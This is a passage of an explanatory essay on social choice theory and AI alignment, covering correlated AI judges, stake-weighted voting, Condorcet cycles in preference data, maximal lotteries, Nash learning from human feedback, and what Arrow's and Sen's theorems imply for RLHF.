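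Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy.

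The 22-point gap was the largest that Kohli found. In two other collections of sentences, the shortfall was 14.0 and 7.6 points, though in both the best single model beat the panel. The scoring counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with most of the people, but on an ambiguous sentence the smaller group may have had a good reading. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation. Later models may well make fewer mistakes, but that would not by itself make their mistakes independent. Human judgments of the same sentences overlapped less, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. When a developer asks several models to vote on the better response, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

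The theorem requires an answer that is correct before anyone votes. For a question of value, like the one about the comic sketch, it's hard to say what that answer would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on jury theorems says that it needn't be a deep moral truth, and that norms a society already shares would be enough if they existed before the vote. The article adds that the usual difficulty in politics is an ambiguous question, as when some voters choose the candidate who would best serve the public and others choose the one they like most. Raters who have to pick the "better" response face the same ambiguity. If some report their own taste while others guess what most users need, the total is poor evidence of either what raters like or what users need.

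Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, raise two more problems with using the theorem to defend public votes on an AI system's values. Many people favor such votes because they doubt that anyone can know the right values, and that doubt is hard to reconcile with a theorem that assumes right answers. And if there are right answers, a panel of ethicists could use the theorem to argue that only ethicists should vote.

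### Equal respect

*Authority, Equality and Democracy* holds that "Few things become good or desirable only because most people want them". It bases equal political power on fairness instead, arguing that people who must live under a common decision have a claim to an equal part in making it. Thomas Christiano's *Political Equality* similarly argues that people should have equal means, beginning with votes, of getting what they want in decisions about the shared features of a society. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that majority decision respects people who disagree by giving each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's.

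This argument does not require the majority to be right, so the problems with juries do not undermine it. It also suits AI, where people disagree about values in good faith and no developer can prove that one set of values is correct. Steingrüber and Baum describe the public's consent as a political justification that substitutes for such proof.

Steingrüber and Baum then ask what needs to be justified. If an assistant refuses on moral grounds to buy meat for its user, somebody else's values have limited what that user can do. They think whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to a shop, is no more coerced than a customer whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If one assistant has become the standard way to shop, the refusal is much closer to a law, and the people under it can demand a say. So the public's claim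 to a vote gets stronger as alternatives disappear, and a developer could weaken that claim by making sure that differently trained systems remain available.

Giving people an equal say does not require majority rule. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, distinguishes three ideas that people often conflate. Democracy requires decisions to respond to what a group's members want, political equality requires each member to have an equal chance of influence, and majority rule requires the option with the most votes to win. Drawing one ballot at random to decide meets the first two requirements, but the option with the most votes can lose.

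The best reply comes from T. M. Scanlon's work on whom to rescue when one cannot rescue everyone, which Saunders discusses. If a coin toss decided between groups of 55 and 45, the ten extra people in the larger group could complain that the odds would have been the same without them. This is a good argument against the coin toss, but not against a random ballot, under which the ten extra people raise their side's chance from 50% to 55%. Equal respect therefore rules out ignoring numbers, but it leaves open whether the larger group should always win or just win more often.

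### High stakes and permanent losers

Suppose a change to an assistant makes 55 people better off by 1 unit each and 45 people worse off by 3. It passes by 55 votes to 45, and the group as a whole loses:

$$55 \times 1 - 45 \times 3 = -80$$

The college-admissions assistant that learned to mention grants less was a case of this kind.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose replacing equal power with this principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." When stakes are about equal, which they think is true of general elections, each person gets one vote. When stakes differ, people with more at stake get votes that count for more. With votes weighted this way, the change in the example now loses by 135 to 55.

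They back the principle with a theorem. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. Each person's vote between x and y gets the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the total weight for x minus the total weight for y equals

$$\sum_i f(I_i(x)) - \sum_i f(I_i(y))$$

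The weighted vote always chooses the option with the higher total. When there are more than two options, it also cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the options are ranked by their totals.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone can know the stakes well enough to set the weights without already knowing the best decision, so a vote is still needed. Stakes show how much a decision matters to someone, not which side that person is on. This seems right. A company can know that financial-aid advice matters more to poor applicants than to rich ones and still have to ask which of two explanations they find more useful. But whoever assigns the weights has a great deal of power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey try to limit it by tying stakes to people's real interests, so that nobody gets a larger vote just by feeling strongly. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected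 Principle*, also discuss weighting votes but find serious objections to this way of weighting them.

Defenders of simple majority rule point out that people with little at stake in an election often stay home. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, this effect is strong enough that, when voting is optional and takes time or effort, majority rule in large elections produces the outcome that is best for total welfare. This defense does not carry over to the usual way of collecting preferences for AI systems, because paid raters judge the comparisons they are given whether or not they care, and the people with the most at stake may not be among the raters.

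Permanent minorities pose a different problem, because they can arise even when stakes are equal. Suppose five of nine voters always agree. The other four can vote, but their votes never change the outcome. Saunders says that asking them to accept majority rule is like asking them to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further and argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality, the value meant to support it. He argues that majoritarians overlook the power of numbers. People whose opinions are widely shared benefit from others' votes as well as their own, an advantage that members of a permanent minority never have.

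A majoritarian can reply that nobody has a right to win, only a right to an equal vote, and that the four lose because few people agree with them. That is a good reply for a single decision, but it gets weaker with every further decision that goes the same way, because the point of having a vote is to have some influence. Political theorists generally find majority rule easiest to defend where alliances shift from issue to issue, so that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Still, a group doesn't earn a share of victories just by being small. Saunders is willing to exclude the Ku Klux Klan, but because its policies are unjust, not because it has few members.

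Saunders also notes that even if everyone in the majority wanted the minority to win sometimes, they would struggle to arrange it, because they would have no way to agree on who should switch sides and when. An AI developer doesn't have this problem, since one organization sees all the judgments and decides what to do with them. It can choose to share out wins over many decisions.

### What a majority should not decide

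The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued that each person should have the final word on certain private matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether to sleep on one's left or right side. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that these rights, which people usually treat as limits on democracy, follow from the same principle as democracy does. If only one person has a stake in a decision, that person should have all the power over it.

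Many requests to AI systems affect some people much more than others. How bluntly an assistant criticizes an unpublished poem matters to the poet and hardly anyone else, so even a 90% majority for gentle criticism has little claim to decide it. Poison-making instructions matter to everyone who might drink the poison. A comic sketch about a religious leader falls somewhere in between. One person asks for it in private, but others may see it later, and believers may feel that its existence injures them. To decide whether that feeling gives them a stake, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would ask how the sketch affects their interests. That is the right question, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides will disagree about what those interests are.

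Majorities can also be wrong in ways that hurt people, and Kazeev and Phan give several examples. UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and in some countries most adults think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Surveys across much of the Middle East, Africa and Eurasia find that majorities reject homosexuality. A system that followed the local majority would have to accept these views. Kazeev and Phan conclude that one should judge a norm separately from the process that produced it, since a fair vote can produce a bad norm.

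Under one proposal, developers would fix a minimum standard that no vote can lower. The system should be competent at solving people's problems, and should do so only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Local preference would decide a wide range of matters beyond this standard, including conflicts between individual and community or between economic growth and conservation. Critics may object that the standard is just modern Western culture, but the proposal's response is that each part of it can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. For instance, a statement's accuracy depends on the facts, regardless of how many people believe it.

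That answer is convincing for facts. If most raters prefer a false statement, the system should still not make it, and this deprives the majority of nothing it was entitled to. For the moral examples, the floor helps much less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They report that physical punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalize consensual gay sex, so lawfulness alone will not protect the people affected. They do say that the rule of law means predictable rules applied to everyone, not obedience to every statute. But their list omits equality and freedom from violence, which are what the examples are about.

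If developers add such values, someone has to choose them. Waldron objects to taking rights out of the majority's hands because people disagree about rights as much as about anything else, and the smaller group that decides instead will disagree too. For an AI system, that group is likely to be a company's employees. Kazeev and Phan would have developers publish the floor with reasons and let outsiders challenge it. This makes the decision easier to criticize but doesn't give the critics a vote. Steingrüber and Baum settle on a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, and leave open who should decide which questions.

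### Where a majority vote is the only answer

Put exactly, May's theorem forces the majority's choice when six things are true:

1. Everyone gets the same decision.
2. There are two options.
3. Every person counts equally.
4. Neither option has a head start.
5. The rule has no information about how strongly people feel.
6. The rule makes no use of chance.

The rule must also produce a result for every list of votes, and extra support must help an option and break ties. In the comic sketch example, suppose that refusal is no longer available and that the developer must choose one response for all users, may not mix the two, counts the 100 raters equally, has no special reason for caution, and knows only which response each rater prefers. The developer must then choose the full sketch, which 55 raters prefer and 45 don't. If any of these six conditions fails, majority rule may still be the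 best choice, but it has to be justified on other grounds.

Parliaments usually have to make one decision for everyone, such as the speed limit on a road. An AI system answers people one at a time, so it can give short answers to users who like them without changing anyone else's. Matters of style therefore often don't require a collective decision. A common rule is still necessary where answers affect third parties, as with questions about poison. It is also necessary where the system has no information about the person asking and needs a default, or where people are entitled to the same treatment, as when applicants ask an official chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit.

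Choices are limited to two options mostly because of how developers collect data. Raters see responses in pairs, but a model can write an enormous number of responses, including many that fall between harsh and gentle. Genuine yes-or-no questions tend to be about rules, such as whether an assistant may ever volunteer an opinion on an election candidate.

Counting everyone equally is reasonable when choosing a default tone, which affects all users to about the same degree. It is hard to justify for the admissions assistant, or for how a system talks to people in a mental-health crisis, because most of the people judging those answers will never need them. Starting with no preference between the two options is also fine for tone, but it is wrong when one response is false or could get someone killed.

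The standard pairwise comparison leaves out strength of preference only because developers designed it that way. Ratings like those in PRISM record it, but they are hard to compare between people, since one person's 80 out of 100 may be another's 60. That is a reason to use the ratings carefully, but they are still informative.

Of the conditions for majority rule, the one about chance fits AI worst. A city council would need a new procedure to decide by lottery, but a language model's policy already consists of probabilities, so it can mix two responses without new machinery. Whether it should do so depends on the request. It could reasonably give two people different versions of the same joke, but not different answers about the safe dose of the same medicine.

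## Majority rule with three or more options

Majority rule picks a winner between any two responses unless they tie, but with three responses it can fail to pick one, even if every rater has clear and consistent preferences.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave their job. Response x is a short, direct answer, y is a long answer that goes through every consideration, and z asks about the user's circumstances first. The raters form three groups.

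- 40% rank x ≻ y ≻ z. They want an answer straight away, preferably a short one.
- 35% rank y ≻ z ≻ x. They want thoroughness, and a short answer to such a big question strikes them as careless.
- 25% rank z ≻ x ≻ y. They want the assistant to ask first, and would sooner read a short guess than a long one.

| Contest | Raters for the first | Raters for the second |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 65% | 35% |
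| y against z | 75% | 25% |
| z against x | 60% | 40% |

So x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, which is called a Condorcet cycle. A different pair of groups makes up the majority in each comparison, so the cycle can occur even though no individual's preferences are cyclic.

Whichever response the developer picks, at least 60% of raters prefer the same alternative to it. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because the winner depends on the order. If x faces y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y faces z first, the final winner is x, and if z faces x first, the final winner is y.

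A reward model cannot represent these majorities, because it would need to score x above y, y above z, and z above x. In the comic-sketch example, no Bradley–Terry scores could match the size of every majority, but here no scores of any kind can even put the majority's choice higher in every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, such scores exist exactly when there is no cycle.

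Standard training still gives each response a score. Under the idealised conditions in which it ranks responses by Borda count, y comes first with 110 points per 100 raters, ahead of x with 105 and z with 85. The system would learn to give y, the long answer, although 65% of raters prefer the short one.

### How often cycles occur

Theoretical estimates depend heavily on what one assumes about people's rankings. One convention is to treat every possible division of the public among the six rankings of three options as equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives a chance of exactly 1/16 that a large electorate has no Condorcet winner under that assumption. Liu and colleagues simulated the same case and got about 6%.

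They also studied what happens as the number of responses grows. In their main model, the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response at random with probability proportional to its weight among those left. At least three raters do this independently, and the weights stay within fixed limits. With n responses,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

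where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and the range of weights. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model almost certainly cannot represent human preferences accurately.

That conclusion is too strong, because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers response i to response j is

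$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the public prefers the first to the second, 67% the second to the third, and 75% the first to the third. There is no cycle, and a reward model could describe this public perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a few people about a huge number of responses, many of them nearly equal in popularity. A developer with three raters per prompt may well find such cycles in the data, but in this model they are sampling noise.

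Independent random rankings also lack the structure that real disagreements often have. Suppose responses differ only in how blunt they are, and each rater prefers responses closer to their own ideal. The response that best suits the middle rater then beats any blunter one, because the middle rater and everyone who likes gentler answers prefer it. By the same reasoning, it beats any gentler one. Cycles can arise only when raters disagree along more than one dimension, such as length and whether to ask questions first.

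In public elections, a missing Condorcet winner is very rare. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and all but two had one. Of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, only 74% had one. Ties as well as cycles can leave an election without a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also counts sports results and city rankings as elections, found an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of its cases. In another 8%, some option tied at least one contest but lost none. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to another, which requires a cycle. Among the city rankings, that share was 35%.

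The evidence on language models is mostly indirect. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested how often an AI judge contradicted itself in this way when comparing long answers, finding rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates measure inconsistency within one judge, whereas a Condorcet cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters choosing the best language model. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the voters were measures rather than people, and the researchers searched every combination of three measures for a cycle, which made finding one more likely.

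When a large public chooses among a few clearly different responses, elections are probably the better guide, so one response will usually beat each of the others. Cycles are more likely when there are many responses of similar quality, but then the choice between them also matters less.

### A lottery that no other lottery beats

When responses form a cycle, a policy can choose among them at random instead of always picking the same one. The maximal lottery is one way to set the probabilities. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing it, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984.

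It starts from the margin M(a, b), the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. In the example, x beats y by 30 points, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 20. Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The player whose response the public prefers gains the margin, and the other player loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. A player may also choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like. A maximal lottery p is a mix that does not lose on average to any other mix q:

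$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such mix exists.

In the example, the mix must break exactly even against each response. If it came out ahead against one that it uses, and at least even against the rest, it would also come out ahead against itself, which is impossible. This gives three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
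\text{against } x: &\quad 20\,p(z) - 30\,p(y) = 0 \\
\text{against } y: &\quad 30\,p(x) - 50\,p(z) = 0 \\
\text{against } z: &\quad 50\,p(y) - 20\,p(x) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

So p(z) is 1.5 times p(y), and p(x) is 2.5 times p(y). Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the policy should give x 50% of the time, y 20% and z 30%.

These probabilities differ from the shares of people who like each response best, which are 40%, 35% and 25%. More people rank y first than z, yet the lottery gives z more often. A policy that matched the first-choice shares would lose to one that always gave x, by about 53% to 47%, so it is not maximal. Randomizing therefore doesn't guarantee representation. The lottery's probabilities are set so that no majority prefers another policy, and the definition doesn't tie a group's size to how often it gets its favorite.

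The mismatch can be quite perverse. In this kind of cycle, the probability of x is one minus twice the share of people whose favourite is z. The probability of y depends in the same way on the share who favour x, and the probability of z on the share who favour y. The table shows what happens when some raters move from the y group to the x group.

| First choices for x, y, z | Lottery gives x | Lottery gives y | Lottery gives z |
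|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 49%, 26%, 25% | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 51%, 24%, 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the first two rows, 9% of raters move x from last place to first and z from second place to last. The lottery then picks z much more often, but x no more often than before. After another 2% of raters make the same switch, the lottery always picks x.

### When one response beats all the others

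In the last row, x has become a Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Any policy that sometimes gave another response would lose to one that always gave x, because the two would tie when both gave x and x would win the rest of the time. A 51% majority therefore gets its preferred response every time, just as a 99% majority would. If two people in every hundred then change their minds, the policy can switch completely to the other response.

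Liu and colleagues point out that, leaving ties aside, a maximal lottery uses either one response or at least three, so a public that splits 55–45 between two responses never gets a mixture. They nevertheless present such lotteries as a way to preserve minority preferences, because under their model a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. Like their result on cycles, this depends on the number of raters staying fixed. If the whole public follows the Luce model and one response has the highest weight, that response beats every other and the lottery always chooses it.

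Maximal lotteries are appealing because of their other properties. They only choose responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. For example, if the assistant could also refuse to discuss jobs, and everyone liked that option least, the lottery would never choose it.

Exact copies do not distort the result either. If a second copy of x joins the three responses, the two copies share x's 50% and nothing else changes. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect the lottery, however similar they are. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer A to B, a slightly better-worded version of B might beat A and receive all of the probability.

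*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) lists further advantages of maximal lotteries, including participation and reinforcement. Participation roughly means that nobody does worse by voting. Reinforcement means that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they would also choose it when combined. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences.

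One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds here only in a probabilistic sense. Removing a response that the lottery never selects leaves the lottery unchanged. But if y is removed from the example, only x and z remain, and because z beats x 60–40, its probability rises from 30% to 100%.

### Nash learning

A prompt has too many possible responses to list them all and solve the equations. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to train a language model towards the same target. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that this target is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two responses are equally likely to choose either.

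Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. A developer can start with a language model prompted to say which answer is better, then train it further on human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. It also depends less on which responses are in the training data. A reward model's score for a response reflects how that response fared against the others in the data, so the score can change when the data does.

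The preference model supplies the payoff of a game between two policies, π and π′. Each writes a response, and the payoff is the chance that a random person prefers π's. Training aims for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

If both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

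Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another response to the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first response.
4. Training makes the first response more likely if the estimate is above one half and less likely if it is below, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

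In pure self-play, the policy plays against itself, so training can cycle. If the policy mostly gives x, training shifts it to z, which beats x, then to y, which beats z, and then back to x. The average of these policies can still approach equilibrium, but using it would require storing many copies of a very large model.

Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, which steadies the process, so that the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium. After T steps of an idealised version, its distance from equilibrium, measured by KL, is at most

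$$\frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Making the penalty ten times weaker makes this guarantee a hundred times looser. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, not neural networks.

The penalty applies to both players. With μ as the starting model, the payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu)$$

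This game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium, a standard concept in economics. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from this equilibrium by how far the policy would fall short of an even result against its strongest opponent.

With the penalty, the target is no longer exactly the maximal lottery. For two responses A and B, where a share s of people prefer A, the equilibrium is easy to calculate:

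$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}\; e^{(s - 1/2)/\tau}$$

The table assumes a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

| Penalty τ | Policy gives A if 49% prefer it | If 51% prefer it | If 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| none | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A strong penalty removes the sudden flip and leaves the minority's preferred option some probability, but how much depends on the starting model as well as on the minority's size. If the starting model gave A 90% of the time, then with τ = 0.01 and only 49% of people preferring A, the trained policy would still give A 77% of the time, which matches neither the majority's preference nor the proportions in the population.

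### What experiments have found

Munos and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on summarizing text, using the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons, while pure self-play won 49% and training only against the starting model won 15%. The researchers did not claim this proved Nash learning superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned models, whose quality also affects the result.

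Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the voting properties by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 comparisons from an invented population in which 40% ranked red first, green second and blue last, and 60% ranked blue first, red second and green last. The model trained with RLHF almost always said red, the Borda winner. The model trained with self-play preference optimization, a form of Nash learning, almost always said blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the other model still said blue.

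In a third population, with equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model settled on green, purely by chance during training. The experiment shows that training can reach the theoretical target when there are three one-word answers. The drawback is that the 40% who liked red best always got blue, the colour they liked least.

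A preference model can represent a cycle only if it has enough capacity to learn one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers built cycles of three responses by comparing each pair on a different quality, and sometimes added a fourth response that beat the other three. The preference models learned to recognise the dominant response before the cycle, and one small model never learned the cycle. Because the researchers constructed these cycles, the experiment does not measure how often people's preferences form one.

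### Limits of the game

Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern what a game of this kind can achieve even with perfect training. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, changed the payoff from the share of people who prefer a response to some function Ψ of that share. They proved that the game always selects a Condorcet winner exactly when

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \text{ for } t < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

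The payoff only has to reflect which side has the majority. Shi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the right winner. This is reassuring when majorities are large, but on close questions, estimating 49% when the truth is 51% can let the wrong side decide the whole outcome. Small samples of raters often produce such errors.

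For the policy to stay within the Smith set, the payoff must also treat the two players symmetrically, at least if it has no sudden jump at one half. For a preference model, this means that the estimated chances that people prefer y to y′ and y′ to y must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. With those models, the policy might give responses that lose to every member of the Smith set.

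Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium in which the policy matches a chosen target, such as the share of people who favor each response. This is true even if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A developer who wants proportional outcomes will therefore need more than a new payoff for the same two-player game.

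Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, found a related weakness when a system shows a user several responses and lets the user pick. If Nash learning has converged on the majority's favourite, drawing three responses yields the same one three times, and the 49% who wanted something else gain nothing. They proved that in some cases extra draws cannot raise the guaranteed win rate meaningfully above one half.

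Their alternative is a game with more players, in which each policy is rewarded when people prefer its response to all the others, so a policy benefits from covering tastes that the others miss. At equilibrium of the game with k + 1 players, if k responses are drawn from the policy, there is at least a k/(k + 1) chance that a random user likes one of them at least as much as a single response from any rival policy. That is two thirds for two responses and three quarters for three, and no method can guarantee more in general.

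## What Arrow's theorem implies for learned values

Majority rule can produce a cycle. The Borda count never does, but a response nobody wants can change its winner. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings must have some fault. His result is much narrower than the claim people often cite it to prove, that AI systems cannot learn values democratically.

### Five conditions that cannot all hold

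Arrow looked for a rule that turns a profile into a collective ranking. With three or more responses and a finite number of raters, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- All profiles: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Collective ordering: the result ranks any two responses or ties them, and it is consistent, so that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
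- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always become the collective ones.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that very few voting rules satisfy independence, while practically every rule works for all profiles, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

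The request for advice about leaving a job shows why the conditions clash. The options were a short answer (x), a long one (y) and a question about the user's circumstances (z). Of the raters, 40% ranked x ≻ y ≻ z, 25% ranked z ≻ x ≻ y, and 35% ranked y ≻ z ≻ x. If a rule follows the 65% who prefer x to y, any position it gives z will contradict at least one other majority, either the 60% who prefer z to x or the 75% who prefer y to z.

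- If x ends up above z, the 40% have got their way on that pair against everyone else.
- If z ends up level with x or above it, then z is also above y, and the 25% have got their way on that pair against everyone else.

Either way, a smaller group has overruled everyone else on some pair of responses. Independence means that this group must win again whenever people divide the same way over that pair, whatever they think of the third response.

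If a group can put one option above another against everyone else, it can do so for any pair. Suppose the group can put x above y. Let its members rank x ≻ y ≻ z, while everyone else puts y first and orders x and z in any way. The group gets x above y, and unanimity puts y above z, so x must be above z, however the others rank those two. Similar steps extend the group's control to every other pair. The full proof starts with the whole population, which has this control by unanimity, and repeatedly splits the controlling group until it is one person.

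### A refusal that picks the winner

In the comic-sketch example, 55 raters ranked A ≻ B ≻ C and 45 ranked B ≻ C ≻ A, where A is the full sketch, B the gentler version and C a refusal. The Borda count chose B, by 145 points to A's 110. If the developer removes C, a first place is worth one point and a last place nothing, so A wins by 55 to 45, even though no rater has changed how they rank A against B.

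Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's rankings, not in the list of options, but the Borda count fails that version too. If the 45 come to dislike refusals and rank B ≻ A ≻ C, A wins by 155 to 145, even though everyone still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

B also wins by 145 to 110 if C is a slightly clumsier rewording of B instead of a refusal. Everyone ranks the rewording just below B, where they had ranked the refusal, so the rankings don't change. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that the number of variants in the pool reflects sampling and filtering as much as what people want. A developer could decide a close contest without noticing, by leaving a paraphrase in the pool.

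On this profile, majority rule ranks A above B above C, and A beats B whether or not C is included. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that each rule breaks a condition on some profile, not that it does so on every profile or most profiles.

### Does the theorem rule out democratic alignment?

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) infers from Arrow's theorem that no definition of society's best interest can be "simultaneously fair, consistent, and non-dictatorial". Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a system while treating all raters the same. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rule, for instance in a model's documentation, and build systems for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

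The inference from Arrow doesn't work because many rules treat all raters the same, including majority rule and the Borda count. The theorem means that each of them must break one of the other conditions. Mishra is right that two developers with the same raters could end up with different systems because they count the votes differently. Disclosure therefore seems a good idea, but because several rules are defensible rather than because none are.

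Mishra's second argument uses the liberal paradox, a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and thinks it a waste if nobody does.

- Prude ranks: nobody reads it ≻ Prude reads it ≻ Lewd reads it.
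- Lewd ranks: Prude reads it ≻ Lewd reads it ≻ nobody reads it.

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the final say over whether they read the book themselves. Prude chooses not to read it, which rules out the outcome where he does. Lewd chooses to read it, which rules out the outcome where nobody does. The only outcome left is Lewd reading it, but both men would rather Prude read it, so unanimity rules that out too. Sen proved that no rule that works for all profiles can respect unanimity and also give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

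Mishra adapts the story to two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is complicated. The rankings he gives don't produce a conflict, because choosing "not fascist" respects both raters' rights and unanimity. Other rankings would produce one, but what an AI system tells the public about a party is not really a private matter for either rater.

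Mishra's better example is a student who doesn't want a classroom assistant to use language that the student considers racist. The assistant can follow each student's wishes in that student's own conversations. Sen's paradox would then arise only if students cared a great deal about what the assistant said to other students, as Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading. In that case the developer would have to override a unanimous wish to meddle, which seems a minor drawback. Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect does not follow, because Sen's conflict arises only for some preference profiles.

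### What each way out gives up

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* argues that the classic theorems don't apply directly to RLHF because it differs from voting. This is correct, but the problem remains, because a developer avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping one of its conditions or assumptions, and every way of doing so has a drawback.

| Way out | What it gives up | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
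| Use how strongly people feel | The assumption that only rankings count | One person's scores must be comparable with another's |
| Rely on disagreements having a simple structure | All profiles | The rule may fail when people disagree in other ways |
| Rank responses only where people broadly agree | A complete collective ordering | No guidance on disputed questions |
| Choose by lottery | A fixed collective ranking | The same request can get different answers |
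| Give each user a separate answer | One decision for everyone | No help where answers affect other people |
| Let opinions of third responses count | Independence | The choice of responses to compare can affect the winner |

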